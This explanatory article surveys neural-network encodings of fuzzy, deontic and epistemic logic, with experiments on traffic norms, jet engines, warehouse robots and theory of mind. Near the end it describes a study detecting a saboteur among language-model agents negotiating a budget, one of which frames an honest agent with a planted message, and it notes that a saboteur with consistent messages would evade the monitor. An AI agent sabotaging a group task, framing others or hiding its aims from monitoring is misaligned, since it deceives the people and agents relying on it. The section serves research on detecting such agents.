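The first term is zero at p = q = 0.5, as is the convex loss for "stop or reverse, but not both". The second term is 0.25 there, so it pushes the network away from this undecided output. The researchers report that either term alone leads to a useless solution.

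They tested the method on school mathematics problems with Mistral-7B, a small open model. The model's most frequent answer was right 43.8 percent of the time, while the logic-trained judge reached 53.1 percent and a judge trained on labelled answers reached 61.2 percent. They also tried a product t-norm for the rule that exactly one of the competing answers is correct. Accuracy was about the same, at 53.0 percent, when they added up the scores of solutions with the same answer. When they used only the highest score, the product t-norm reached 46.4 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for the original loss.

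Language models also have a consistency problem that no choice of connectives solves. A Łukasiewicz loss has the same value for a formula and its double negation, but a model may answer a question differently when it is reworded as a double negation. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's answers changed in 32.0 percent of cases when the question was reworded using De Morgan's laws. LoGIST, a training method that uses the logical structure of the question, reduced this to 15.9 percent, although the training questions contained only implications.

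## Encoding obligation and permission

Deontic logic has separate operators for obligation and permission, so it can express that a car that drove through a red light still ought to have stopped. Modal logic neural networks give statements that use these operators degrees of truth and gradients, so a designer can train on them.

### Obligation as truth in every acceptable situation

Logicians usually interpret such operators with a Kripke model, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

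- a set of situations, which logicians call worlds
- an accessibility relation, which links each situation to the ones that count when judging it
- a valuation, which gives every proposition a truth value in every situation

For norms, the accessible situations are the acceptable ones. The formula □φ, read "φ is obligatory", is true in a situation if φ holds in every situation that is acceptable from there. The formula ◇φ, read "φ is permitted", is true if φ holds in at least one such situation. Either operator can be defined from the other, because φ is permitted exactly when "not φ" isn't obligatory.

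The actual situation doesn't have to be acceptable, so "stopping is obligatory" can be true while the car is moving. Knowledge works differently. An agent can never rule out the actual situation, so whatever it knows is true.

Standard deontic logic requires only that every situation has at least one acceptable situation, a condition called seriality. The online text *Deontic Logic* explains that seriality corresponds to axiom D, which rules out being obliged both to do something and not to do it. Whatever is obligatory is therefore also permitted.

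In Sulc's tutorial, the situations are moments of a drive, and the relation links each moment to the permitted next ones. "Obligatory" therefore means "true after every permitted move".

### Graded operators

In a modal logic neural network, the relation is a matrix A. The entry A(w, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the degree to which situation v is acceptable from situation w. Obligation requires, for every v, that if v is acceptable, φ holds in v. The Łukasiewicz implication gives this requirement the truth degree min(1, 1 − A(w, v) + φ(v)), and "every" becomes a minimum:

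□φ(w) = the minimum over all v of 1 − A(w, v) + φ(v), cut off at 1

Permission requires some v that is acceptable and in which φ holds. It therefore uses the Łukasiewicz "and" with a maximum:

◇φ(w) = the maximum over all v of A(w, v) + φ(v) − 1, cut off at 0

A situation with A(w, v) = 0 contributes at least 1 to the minimum, so it has no effect, while one with A(w, v) = 1 contributes the truth degree of φ in that situation. Logicians had studied graded operators like these since the early 1990s. Sulc and Naddour present learning the matrix as their own addition.

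Because an exact minimum sends its whole gradient to the smallest term, the network uses a smooth version with a temperature τ:

smin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −τ log(e^(−x₁/τ) + … + e^(−xₙ/τ))

The error of this approximation has a simple limit. If m is the smallest of the n terms, the largest part of the sum is e^(−m/τ). The sum is therefore at least e^(−m/τ) and at most n times as much. Applying −τ log to both limits gives

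m − τ log n ≤ smin ≤ m

The smooth minimum is thus never above the exact minimum and is below it by at most τ log n. The smooth maximum is never below the exact maximum and is above it by at most the same amount. At the usual temperature of τ = 0.1, the largest possible error is 0.21 for 8 situations but 0.99 for 20,000, and an error that large makes the result worthless. Sulc and Naddour therefore lower the temperature as the number of situations grows, or restrict each situation's minimum and maximum to the few situations most accessible from it.

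The derivative of the smooth □ with respect to A(w, v) is negative, and its size is the share of v's term in the sum. That share is large only when the term is small, which requires v to be acceptable and φ to fail there. Gradient descent therefore mainly lowers permissions for situations that violate the rule.

The matrix can take two forms. In the dense form, every entry has its own parameter, so 20,000 situations need 400 million parameters. An entry that no rule or example tests keeps its starting value, so a high permission can mean either that the evidence supports it or that training never changed it. In the metric form, small networks turn the features of two situations into lists of numbers, and the entry depends on how well the lists match. A situation that never occurred in training then gets its permissions from its features.

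### The red-light rule as an obligation

In Sulc's example, a car is waiting at a red light, with three possible next situations. The rule is □(red → not move), and the matrix starts with the permissions in the second column.

| Next situation | Permission A | "Red implies not move" | Term for □(red → not move) | Term for ◇move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting at red | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
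| Drive off on green | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Drive through on red | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rule holds to degree 0.40, the smallest of its terms, so its violation loss is 0.60. Moving on is permitted to degree 0.90, the largest term for "move", because the car may drive off on green.

Training on the rule lowers the permission to drive through a red light from 0.6 to about 0.03, where the loss reaches zero. The rule then holds to degree 0.97, and moving on green is still permitted to degree 0.90.

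Training stops at 0.03 instead of 0 because Sulc's loss is 1 minus the upper of the two truth bounds that the network computes for □. The lower bound is the smooth minimum, and the upper bound is an average that gives the smallest terms the most weight. The term of 1.1 for driving off on green raises this average to 1, and so lowers the loss to 0, while the forbidden move still has a permission of 0.03.

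Using the lower bound in the loss would be worse. Even with driving on red fully forbidden, the terms would be 1, 1.1 and 1, and their smooth minimum would be only 0.91. If training could change all three permissions, it could reduce the remaining loss only by forbidding the car to wait and to drive off on green.

In this example, the loss changes the model of what is permitted but not the driver's policy, so the car runs red lights as often after this training as before. The 0.6 here is the degree of permission the matrix assigns to driving on red, not the policy's output for "move" as in the earlier example. To change the car's behavior, the designer has to connect the matrix to the policy, for instance by blocking moves with low permission or by adding a loss for choosing them.

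The modal operator also adds little when the designer asserts one such rule in every situation. With the exact minimum, the loss is zero if and only if each permission is at most the truth degree of the rule in the next situation. Sulc points out that summing or averaging the violations over all pairs of situations gives the same zero-loss solutions and changes only how the gradient is distributed. The operators are more useful when a designer wants to query the trained matrix further, for example to check whether moving is permitted at all.

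### Forbidding everything

The rule would also hold if none of the three moves were permitted in the matrix. If every entry in a row is 0, every term for □φ is at least 1, so every φ is obligatory. "Move" and "do not move" are then both obligatory, and nothing is permitted. The rule is again satisfied vacuously, this time because the set of permitted situations is empty rather than because a condition is false.

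Seriality, the condition that at least one situation is permitted, prevents φ from being more obligatory than it is permitted. To train on this condition, the designer asserts that some situation is permitted. The truth degree of this assertion is the largest permission in the row. If the permission for some situation v is 1, then □φ is at most φ(v) and ◇φ is at least φ(v), so □φ cannot exceed ◇φ. If the largest permission is only m, □φ can exceed ◇φ by up to 2(1 − m).

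The obvious penalty for seriality, 1 minus the smooth maximum of the row, doesn't work properly because the smooth maximum overshoots. With eight situations and a temperature of 0.1, the penalty is zero for a row in which every permission is about 0.79. Sulc and Naddour repair it by first subtracting the largest possible error:

seriality loss = max(0, 1 − smax + τ log n)²

This loss is zero only if some entry is exactly 1. The network computes its entries with an S-shaped function that approaches 1 without reaching it, so training can only bring the loss close to zero.

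Permitting any move satisfies seriality, even if the move is forbidden. In Sulc's traffic study, adding the seriality loss made the network permit a forbidden move again in three of five runs. The smooth maximum sends nearly all of its gradient to the move that already has the highest permission, even if that move is forbidden. Sulc therefore set the permission of forbidden moves to 0 before computing seriality, so that only a move that isn't forbidden could satisfy it.

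### A traffic norm learned from compliant drivers

The traffic study tests whether a network can learn a norm from well-behaved drivers and one written rule. Each of the 384 possible situations combines a car's position, the colour of the light, whether an emergency vehicle is present, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the type of vehicle. In each situation, the car can stay put or advance one position.

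The network never receives the full norm, which allows a car at the stop line to wait at any time but to enter the crosswalk only on green, with no emergency vehicle and no pedestrian closer than 3 metres. The car must not stop in the crosswalk. Sulc simulated 300 drivers who obeyed this norm, producing about 1,570 steps per run. In these drives, pedestrians crossed only on red, and drivers never hesitated at green. Of the 216 situations that had a possible move and a vehicle type used in training, about 81 never occurred, including every situation with a green light and a pedestrian closer than 3 metres.

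The written rule was "never be on the crosswalk with a pedestrian on it". It is correct but incomplete, since it doesn't cover a pedestrian standing 1 or 2 metres away. The modal network trained on three losses:

- one for the demonstrations, which treats the observed moves as permitted and the alternatives in the same situations as forbidden
- one for the written rule
- one for seriality

The first of three simpler baselines was a lookup table that permits exactly the moves it has seen. Scheutz and Little apply a similar principle to a simulated shopper in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, and note that an action missing from the demonstrations may be merely inefficient. The second baseline was the same network trained on the demonstrations alone. The third was that trained network with the written rule added as a filter.

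The test used 2,000 new drivers per run, half of whom broke the norm. Pedestrians now also stood near the crosswalk on green. A model flagged a move if the move's permission was below 0.5. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Lookup | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and filter | Modal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, pedestrian on crosswalk | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
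| Violations flagged, pedestrian at 1–2 m | 100% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Compliant waits flagged | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |
| Situations with no permitted move, out of 216 | 81 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Separation of drivers (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Compliant drivers flagged | 79% | 38% | 38% | 20% |

A driver's score depends on the least permitted move in the drive. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violator scores worse than a randomly chosen compliant driver, so random guessing gives 0.5.

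The network trained on demonstrations alone never flagged a car that entered on green with a pedestrian on the crosswalk. The demonstrations included many cars entering on green but none stopping for a pedestrian there. The lookup table caught these violations only because it forbids any case it does not contain, including correct behaviour.

The modal network scores 100 percent in the first row because it sets forbidden moves to 0, as the filter does. Its gains in the next two rows come from the training losses. Because permissions depend on features, training on the written rule also lowered the permission to enter with a pedestrian 1 metre away, to about 0.5. The rule forbids entering when a pedestrian is on the crosswalk, so seriality raised the permission to wait, although no driver had demonstrated waiting at green. The filter left the car with no permitted move in that situation. A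 designer would have to find those three situations before adding a hand-written exception for them.

The modal network is still weak as a monitor. It caught 29 percent of the violations with a pedestrian at 1 or 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, and it flagged one compliant driver in five. In situations close to the demonstrations, the lookup table did as well as any model. The study is also a small simulation with a norm that its author designed, and the network judged drivers but did not drive.

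### A safety margin for jet engines

Sulc and Naddour applied the same operators to C-MAPSS, a NASA benchmark in which jet engines run until they fail. Each situation is one engine at one point in its life, described by 21 sensors and three settings. The training data cover 260 engines and 48,299 such points. One small network estimates whether an engine will fail within 30 cycles, and another learns the accessibility relation. When an engine has more than 100 cycles left, "safe" should be necessary and "about to fail" should not be possible. When it has fewer than 30 left, "about to fail" should be possible.

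The upper bound on "possibly about to fail" averaged 0.07 for engines with more than 100 cycles left, 0.34 for those with 30 to 100, and 0.93 for those with fewer than 30. The relation's loss had no term for the middle group, so its intermediate value suggests the model learned a gradual measure of wear.

The modal network detected engines about to fail with an AUROC of 0.980 on new engines. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored slightly higher on the same sensors, at 0.988, and the network's own failure estimate scored 0.990 without the modal step. The study shows that the operators can be trained on datasets of realistic size. Because engines don't choose whether to be safe, however, it provides little evidence about encoding norms.

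### Duties that conflict

Suppose that an agent has a duty to do p and an equally weighted duty not to do p. The violation losses are 1 − p and p, so their sum is 1 for every p. The slopes are −1 and 1, which cancel, so the gradient is zero. With weights λ₁ for doing p and λ₂ for not doing it, the loss is

λ₁(1 − p) + λ₂p = λ₁ + (λ₂ − λ₁)p

This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one end. If λ₁ is larger, even by 1 percent, the minimum is at p = 1 and the other duty does not affect the result.

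The red-light and ambulance rules behave in the same way. With the earlier values of 0.8 for "red" and 0.9 for "ambulance behind", their violation losses add up to 0.7 for every value of "move" between 0.2 and 0.9, so any other loss determines where in that range "move" settles. If the car's task is to cross the junction, the task loss pushes "move" up to 0.9, and which duty takes priority then depends on where the car is going. The designer can detect this because the combined violation loss never falls below 0.7 during training.

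Squaring the losses gives a unique minimum, but it isn't useful. With equal weights, (1 − p)² + p² is lowest at p = 0.5, where the car half moves for the ambulance and fulfils neither duty.

In the modal version, the conflict is guaranteed to produce a loss only if seriality holds. Without seriality, the network can reduce the loss to zero by forbidding every situation, which makes both □p and □(not p) fully true. If some situation v is fully permitted, □p is at most p(v) and □(not p) is at most 1 − p(v). With the exact minimum, the two losses therefore sum to at least 1, the same value as before.

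Ranking the norms resolves the conflict if the designer knows which should take precedence. In *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, Dellunde and Godo (2008) attach a grade to each norm but keep the norm either true or false. In their example, a company owes premium customers a discount but forbids discounts on special orders. John is a premium customer with a special order, so standard deontic logic derives a contradiction. If the norm requiring the discount has a lower grade than the norm forbidding it, the contradiction follows only to the lower grade. Dellunde and Godo accept only conclusions that follow to a higher grade than the contradiction, so John gets no discount.

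The stronger norm also wins outright here, but grades and penalty weights differ when there are more than two norms. Two norms with a weight of 0.6 each outweigh a conflicting norm with a weight of 1, because losses add up. In Dellunde and Godo's system, only the order of the grades matters, so no number of minor norms can override a major one. A designer who wants "never hit a pedestrian" to override any number of comfort rules needs this kind of ordering. A weighted sum provides it only if the top weight exceeds the sum of the conflicting weights.

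Dellunde and Godo also use grades as probabilities and combine them with Łukasiewicz connectives. In their example, a disabled shopper chooses between two supermarkets by the probability that people keep the reserved parking places free. Their formula, however, gives the probability that people ought to keep the places free. The obligation can be certain in both supermarkets even if drivers ignore it in one of them, so the formula doesn't give the probability the shopper needs.

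Learned permissions have the same ambiguity. A permission of 0.6 could mean that the model is unsure whether the move is allowed, that the move is somewhat bad, or that the rule against it is minor. In *A Logical Framework for Graded Deontic Reasoning*, Fermüller (2025) insists on separating uncertainty from how good or bad something is. Fermüller also argues that obligations naturally come in degrees, since "you should not kill innocent children" and "you should be polite" hardly seem equally true. The paper introduces a new research project and describes research on explicitly graded obligations as very scarce.

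A designer can treat some conflicts as exceptions and write them into the weaker rule. Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues do this for a football robot in *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems*. The rule against using hands applies unless the robot is a goalkeeper in its own area. The red-light rule would become "if the light is red and no ambulance is behind, do not move". With the values above, its condition has truth degree max(0, 0.8 + 0.1 − 1) = 0, so only the ambulance rule still has a violation loss.

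The network started with 20 of 29 rules and was trained on examples to learn the other nine. It got all 16 outputs right in only 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 5.1 percent for a network that started with no rules. Accuracy reached 91.2 percent only when the designers supplied more of the rules at the start. The designers had to know the exceptions in advance, just as a designer who sets grades or weights has to know the priorities.

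### Duties that arise from a violation

Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another one. Boella and colleagues give the example of spilling a friend's beer in a pub. You shouldn't do it, but if you do, you should buy another. van der Torre and Tan define such contrary-to-duty obligations as those in force only when another obligation has been violated. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they are hard to formalise. In his puzzle, four statements seem consistent and independent of each other:

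1. Jones ought to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be the case that if Jones helps, he tells them beforehand.
3. If Jones doesn't help, he ought not to tell them that he will.
4. Jones doesn't help.

The direct translation into standard deontic logic is □help, □(help → tell), not help → □(not tell), and not help. The first two imply □tell, and the last two imply □(not tell). By axiom D, they can't both be true.

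Moving the □ doesn't solve the problem. If the third statement becomes □(not help → not tell), it follows from the first, because Jones helps in every acceptable situation and the condition is false there. If the second becomes help → □tell, it follows from the fourth, which says that Jones doesn't help and so makes the condition false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, many deontic logics make the statements either inconsistent or logically dependent on one another.

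A learned accessibility relation inherits the inconsistency, because each of the four possible situations violates at least one obligation that applies to Jones once he has decided not to help.

| Situation | Obligations it breaks |
|---|---|
| Helps and tells | "Do not tell" |
| Helps without telling | "If he helps, he tells" |
| Neither helps nor tells | "Help" |
| Tells without helping | "Help" and "do not tell" |

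Forbidding all four gives zero loss for the obligations. If seriality has equal weight, permitting one of the first three to degree a gives a loss of a for the broken obligation and 1 − a for seriality. The total is 1 for every a, so the gradient is zero again and we cannot tell from the network what Jones should do.

Violation losses without □ do better on this puzzle. Let "help" and "tell" be the truth degrees of "Jones helps" and "Jones tells". The first three statements then have the losses 1 − help, max(0, help − tell) and max(0, tell − help). Their sum is 0 if he helps and tells, 1 if he helps without telling, 1 if he does neither, and 2 if he tells without helping. The total loss is therefore lowest when he helps and tells. If "help" is fixed at 0, it is lowest when he does not tell, as the third statement requires.

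The summed loss works because it ranks situations instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Logicians use such rankings to define conditional obligation, written O(φ/ψ), which holds if φ is true in the best of the situations where ψ is true. Fermüller applies this to a puzzle with two norms, "do not murder" and "if you murder, do it gently". Once a murder is certain, a gentle one ranks above a brutal one, although both violate the first norm. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar result by making obligations depend on which facts are assumed, so the duty not to kill holds when no facts are assumed and the duty to kill gently holds once the killing is assumed.

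The ranking depends on the weights. With equal weights, helping without telling is no better than staying at home. Most people would rank helping higher, so the designer has to give the first statement a larger weight than the second.

Even with the right ranking, a learned policy may never acquire the secondary duty. The loss for the third statement, max(0, tell − help), is zero whenever "help" is larger than "tell", so a policy that always helps during training gets no gradient from this rule and learns nothing about what to do if it later fails to help. The designer therefore has to start some training runs after the agent has already broken the primary duty.

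If the duty comes after the violation, the relation between successive situations can also represent both. One row of the matrix forbids driving through on red, and another gives the permitted next moves for a car that has just done so. The two duties then belong to different situations and don't contradict each other. But the descriptions of the situations have to record the violation. In the traffic study they contain only the current position, light, pedestrian distance and vehicles, so a car that ran a red light a moment ago looks the same as one that entered on green. Separating the duties in time also doesn't help with the gentle murder, because the agent has to obey the second norm in the same act that breaks the first.

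## Encoding knowledge and belief

In fog, a car may be unable to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. Without evidence of red, the contradiction loss for the red-light rule is zero, so the car can drive on. A stricter rule would be "do not move unless you know that the light is green". The operators □ and ◇ can express this rule if the accessible situations are those that the agent can't rule out, rather than those that are acceptable.

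### The conditions that separate knowledge from belief

An agent knows φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every situation it can't rule out. In the fog, the car can't rule out a red light, so it doesn't know that the light is green even when it is.

Suppose the light is green and a red light is accessible to degree 0.3. The term for the green situation is 1 and the term for the red one is 1 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, so "the car knows that the light is green" has truth degree 0.7. The rule "move implies K(green)" then has violation loss max(0, move − 0.7), which is 0.3 when "move" is 1. If training can also change the accessibility relation, it can remove this loss by lowering the 0.3 to 0. K(green) then rises to 1, although the car's actual knowledge and driving haven't changed.

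For belief, the accessible situations are those consistent with what the agent believes. Logicians call the knowledge reading epistemic and the belief reading doxastic. Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka treated this as the defining difference between the two.

Each principle about knowledge or belief corresponds to a condition on the relation R, where R(u, v) means that v is accessible from u.

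| Condition | In words | As a formula | Principle | Usual for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, reflexive | Every situation is accessible from itself | R(u, u) | □φ → φ: what the agent knows is true | Knowledge |
| D, serial | Every situation has an accessible one | For every u there is a v with R(u, v) | □φ → ◇φ: the agent doesn't hold both φ and "not φ" | Both |
| 4, transitive | Two steps can be made in one | R(u, v) and R(v, w) imply R(u, w) | □φ → □□φ: the agent knows what it knows | Both |
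| 5, Euclidean | Situations accessible from the same one are accessible from each other | R(u, v) and R(u, w) imply R(v, w) | not □φ → □(not □φ): the agent knows what it doesn't know | Both |
| B, symmetric | Access goes both ways | R(u, v) implies R(v, u) | φ → □◇φ: if φ is true, the agent knows that φ is possible | Knowledge |

The system for knowledge is called S5, and its relation divides the situations into groups whose members the agent can't tell apart. The system for belief, KD45, keeps D, 4 and 5 but drops T.

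Condition T guarantees that a known φ is true, because the actual situation is then one of those in which φ has to hold. With truth degrees, the term for the actual situation w is 1 − A(w, w) + φ(w), so □φ can exceed φ by at most 1 − A(w, w). If a situation is accessible from itself to degree 0.9, the degree to which the agent "knows" something can exceed its truth degree by at most 0.1.

Philosophers dispute some of the other conditions. Hintikka rejected condition 5 for knowledge, and Timothy Williamson argues against condition 4 because observations are slightly inexact. For example, if a car's sensor can't distinguish a distance of 10 metres from 11, or 11 from 12, condition 4 implies that it can't distinguish 10 from 12. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that it can't distinguish any two distances.

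In all Kripke models with a true-or-false accessibility relation, knowledge is closed under implication, so an agent that knows "φ implies ψ" and φ also knows ψ. This can fail when the relation is graded. For example, if the only accessible situation is accessible to degree 0.5, with φ at 0.5 and ψ at 0, then □φ and □(φ → ψ) are both fully true, but □ψ is only 0.5.

A model that contains both knowledge and belief must specify how the two relations fit together. In the frames of *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025), the knowledge relation is the smallest equivalence relation (one that satisfies T, B and 4) containing the belief relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if knowledge satisfies 5, belief satisfies D and agents believe whatever they know, then an agent that believes it knows something does know it. Such a model cannot represent a faulty robot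 that sincerely says "I know that the shelf is occupied" when the shelf is empty. A designer who expects faults therefore has to treat such reports as statements of belief.

### Learning what each robot can see

Sulc tested whether a network can learn an epistemic relation from agents' statements about their own knowledge. A simulated warehouse has eight shelves and four boxes, which gives 70 possible placements. The first of four robots sees shelves 1 to 4, the second 3 to 5, the third 5 to 8, and the fourth only 2 and 7. A robot can't distinguish two placements that match on the shelves it sees. The network isn't told which shelves each robot sees.

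In each of 28 placements, or 40 percent of the total, every robot reports for every shelf that it knows the shelf is occupied, knows it is empty, or doesn't know. The reports contribute these losses:

- "I know that shelf k is occupied": 1 − □(occupied)
- "I know that shelf k is empty": 1 − □(empty)
- "I do not know": (1 − ◇(occupied)) + (1 − ◇(empty))

Training needs both "I know" and "I do not know" reports. An empty accessibility relation satisfies every "I know" report, just as forbidding every move satisfies any obligation, so training on these reports alone makes the relation empty. An "I do not know" report requires one accessible placement in which the shelf is occupied and one in which it is empty. Training only on these reports makes the relation link every placement to every other, since that provides both.

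Sulc compared the dense form of the relation, here a free matrix of 4,900 entries per robot, with a structured metric form that has eight weights and an offset β per robot, or 36 numbers in all:

A(s, s′) = σ(β − the sum of the weights of the shelves on which s and s′ differ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A large weight means the robot notices a difference on that shelf.

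The structured form recovered every robot's set of shelves exactly in all five runs and reproduced every report in the other 42 placements. The free matrix failed on those 42 placements because no report affects their rows. Their entries kept their starting value of 0.02, so each robot appeared to know everything there. For the second robot, the free matrix recovered the correct row in 25 of the 28 reported placements and in none of the others.

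The structured form succeeded because its design matches how the reports were produced. With smaller starting weights, 20 to 30 percent of runs ended with the wrong shelves. Their training loss was two to five times higher, however, so a designer could recognise them without knowing the correct shelves. Simpler methods also did well. Logistic regression reproduced 99 percent of the held-out reports, and a model built by hand from the shelves each robot always reports as known was exact.

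The learned relation was more useful for new questions. If the second robot sees no box on shelves 3 to 5, the four boxes must occupy four of the other five shelves, so the robot knows that at least one of shelves 1 and 2 is occupied, but not which. The structured relation answered all questions of this kind correctly, as well as questions such as "does robot 1 know that robot 2 knows that shelf 3 is occupied?". Classifiers trained on single shelves scored 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Their answers can't be combined with "or", because the robot knows neither that shelf 1 is occupied nor that shelf 2 is.

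### A faulty camera that training can hide

In a second experiment, the third robot's camera always shows a box on shelf 7. In the 35 placements where that shelf is empty, the robot falsely reports knowing that it is occupied. In four of these placements, the other three shelves it sees are occupied, so it counts four boxes and wrongly concludes that shelves 1 to 4 are all empty. One of those shelves holds the remaining box, so each of the four placements adds a second false report, for a total of 39.

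Sulc first trained an unconstrained matrix on reports from all 70 placements. The average accessibility of a placement from itself was 0.96 to 0.98 for the robots with working cameras and 0.48 for the third robot, close to the correct value of 0.50. The third robot's relation had to fail condition T, because a robot can report a false "I know" only if it has ruled out the actual placement.

Imposing T in advance changes what the designer can learn from the result:

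| Treatment of condition T | Third robot's self-access | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Not imposed | 0.48 | Low self-access |
| Fixed exactly at 1 | 1 | Exactly the 39 false reports stay violated |
| Encouraged by a penalty, with the other S5 conditions | 0.98 | Fit to the robot's reports falls from 0.96 to 0.91 |
| Not imposed, with penalties for 4 and 5 only | 0.49 | Low self-access |

With the penalty, the faulty robot looks almost like a working one. The 39 false reports are only 7 percent of its 560 reports, so the network can satisfy T by fitting them poorly, which adds little to its loss. A designer who monitors only the learned relation would conclude that whatever this robot reports as known is true. Sulc advises imposing only conditions known to hold, and leaving out T wherever an agent may have false beliefs.

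When the cameras worked and reports covered only 10 percent of the placements, the same penalties raised the free matrix's accuracy on the other placements from 0.21 to 0.91. They copy what the network learned about one placement to others that the robot can't tell apart from it.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

An agent that works with people may need to know what one person thinks another person believes. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to reason about beliefs. In a typical test story, Anne and Bob are in the kitchen, and a ball is in the box. After Bob leaves, Anne moves the ball to the basket. "Bob thinks the ball is in the box" is a first-order statement, and "Anne thinks Bob thinks the ball is in the box" is a second-order one.

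Sulc's model represents a situation as a set of events that may have happened, such as "the ball was put in the box" and "Anne moved it". A small network reads the story from each person's point of view and estimates the probability that the person saw each event. Suppose it gives Bob 0.9 for the first event and 0.2 for the second. To find how accessible a set is to Bob, the model takes the probability that he saw each event in the set and the probability that he missed each event outside it, and uses the smallest. The set with only the first event is accessible to degree min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the set with both to degree min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.2. The set with both is the most accessible one in which the ball is not in the box, so Bob believes "the ball is in the box" to degree 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

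During training, the network receives only the answers to first-order questions, with no labels for who saw what. At test time, the software rounds the probabilities and applies □ once for each person in the question. To find out what Anne thinks Bob thinks, it takes the events that Anne saw and keeps those that Bob saw too.

A network can also satisfy a belief target trivially. In a pilot, the network satisfied every target of the form "Bob doesn't think the ball is in the basket" by making Bob believe that the ball was nowhere. Sulc therefore added a requirement that each person believe the object is somewhere.

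On stories generated from templates, accuracy fell from 0.95 on first-order questions to 0.79 on fourth-order ones. The same network reached 1.00 at every order when Sulc trained it on the exact answer formula instead of the smooth □, so most of the shortfall comes from training through the smooth operator. A version that answered directly, without nested operators, fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The language model gpt-oss 120B, given the rule in its prompt, fell from 0.95 to 0.66.

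The second test used the Hi-ToM benchmark, which *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced to test language models on beliefs nested up to four levels deep. Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing scores about 6.7 percent, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. The modal network scored 0.99 on first-order questions and 0.90 on fourth-order ones. An exact rule, given who was in the room, scored 1.00 and 0.93. With 60 questions per order, the fourth-order gap is about two questions.

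The 0.90 is weaker evidence of four-level reasoning than it seems. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) found that only 2.5 percent of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions require four distinct levels. In 85 percent of the fourth-order questions, the correct answer is also the object's actual location or the answer to a question with fewer levels. The 0.79 on generated stories is also limited evidence because, as Sulc acknowledges, a parser could recover who saw what from such regular sentences. Sulc also left out Hi-ToM's stories with lies and private messages, which would require another relation to represent whom each person believes.

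### Finding an agent with incoherent statements

Contradictory statements can help identify an unreliable agent. When Sulc replaced one person's report in each theory-of-mind story with a wrong location, that person had the largest contradiction loss in 97 percent of stories, compared with 20 percent by chance.

Sulc and Naddour tried the idea on six agents, all running the same language model, that negotiate a budget of 50,000 dollars over twelve rounds. One of the agents is a saboteur. A text-entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares each message with the claim "the budget is fair". For each agent, the support score gives the lower truth bound L, and 1 minus the contradiction score gives the upper bound U. If an agent's messages score 0.9 for support and 0.7 for contradiction, the bounds are [0.9, 0.3]. L exceeds U by 0.6, so the agent's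 consistency is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The relation is a six-by-six matrix of trust between agents. The training rule is "if i trusts j, then j is consistent", so in this example no other agent should trust the inconsistent one above 0.4. The method identifies the least trusted agent as the saboteur. For comparison, the same language model that plays the agents also acts as a judge, reading the whole transcript and naming the saboteur.

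The table shows how often each method found the saboteur in 15 runs, three with each of five models.

| Scenario | Full method | Text-entailment model alone | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteur openly changes its position | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Saboteur drifts politely while an honest agent is loud | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Saboteur also plants a message framing an honest agent | 15 | 15 | 5 |

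In the subtle second scenario, the judge usually blamed the loud but honest agent. The modal layer didn't cause the improvement, since the text-entailment model did slightly better alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sulc and Naddour conclude that a judge with the same text-entailment scores would do as well as the modal method. They say the modal method is immune to the planted message because text in the saboteur's messages can't change another agent's score. But the text-entailment model alone also found the saboteur in all 15 of these runs, so scoring each agent separately is enough.

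The modal loss can't detect anything that a plain sum of the amounts by which trust exceeds consistency would miss. With an exact minimum, both are zero for the same trust values, as with the red-light obligation. The modal method contributes a trust matrix that an engineer can inspect and trace back to particular messages. The engineer can also choose how long old contradictions count. A reformed saboteur regains trust if the score covers only the last four rounds, but never does if it covers all of them.

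The advantage over the judge also depends on the model. With the four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method found the subtle saboteur in 9 of 12 runs, while the judge never found it. With the one 14-billion-parameter model, both succeeded every time in all three scenarios. This gives little reason to expect an advantage over today's much larger models.

The method also detects incoherence rather than dishonesty. A saboteur who supports the budget in every message while secretly working against it would have consistent bounds and keep the others' trust.

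### Auditing a learned relation

A designer who hasn't imposed the conditions can measure how well they hold after training. For T, the score is the average accessibility of a situation from itself. For condition 4, Sulc and Naddour average the truth degree of "if v is accessible from u and w from v, then w is accessible from u" over all triples of situations u, v and w. Condition 5 works similarly.

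These averages are close to 1 for almost any relation with mostly weak links, even one with no such structure. If two links have accessibility 0.5 each, their Łukasiewicz conjunction is 0, so the implication is fully true even if the third link has accessibility 0.

Strong links can also satisfy conditions 4 and 5 without any real structure. In a column-constant relation, a situation v is accessible to the same degree c(v) from everywhere. Condition 4 then requires max(0, c(v) + c(w) − 1) ≤ c(w), which always holds because c(v) is at most 1. Condition 5 gives the same inequality, so both scores are exactly 1 for any choice of the numbers c. The trust matrix is close to column-constant, since the limit on trust in an agent depends only on that agent's consistency.

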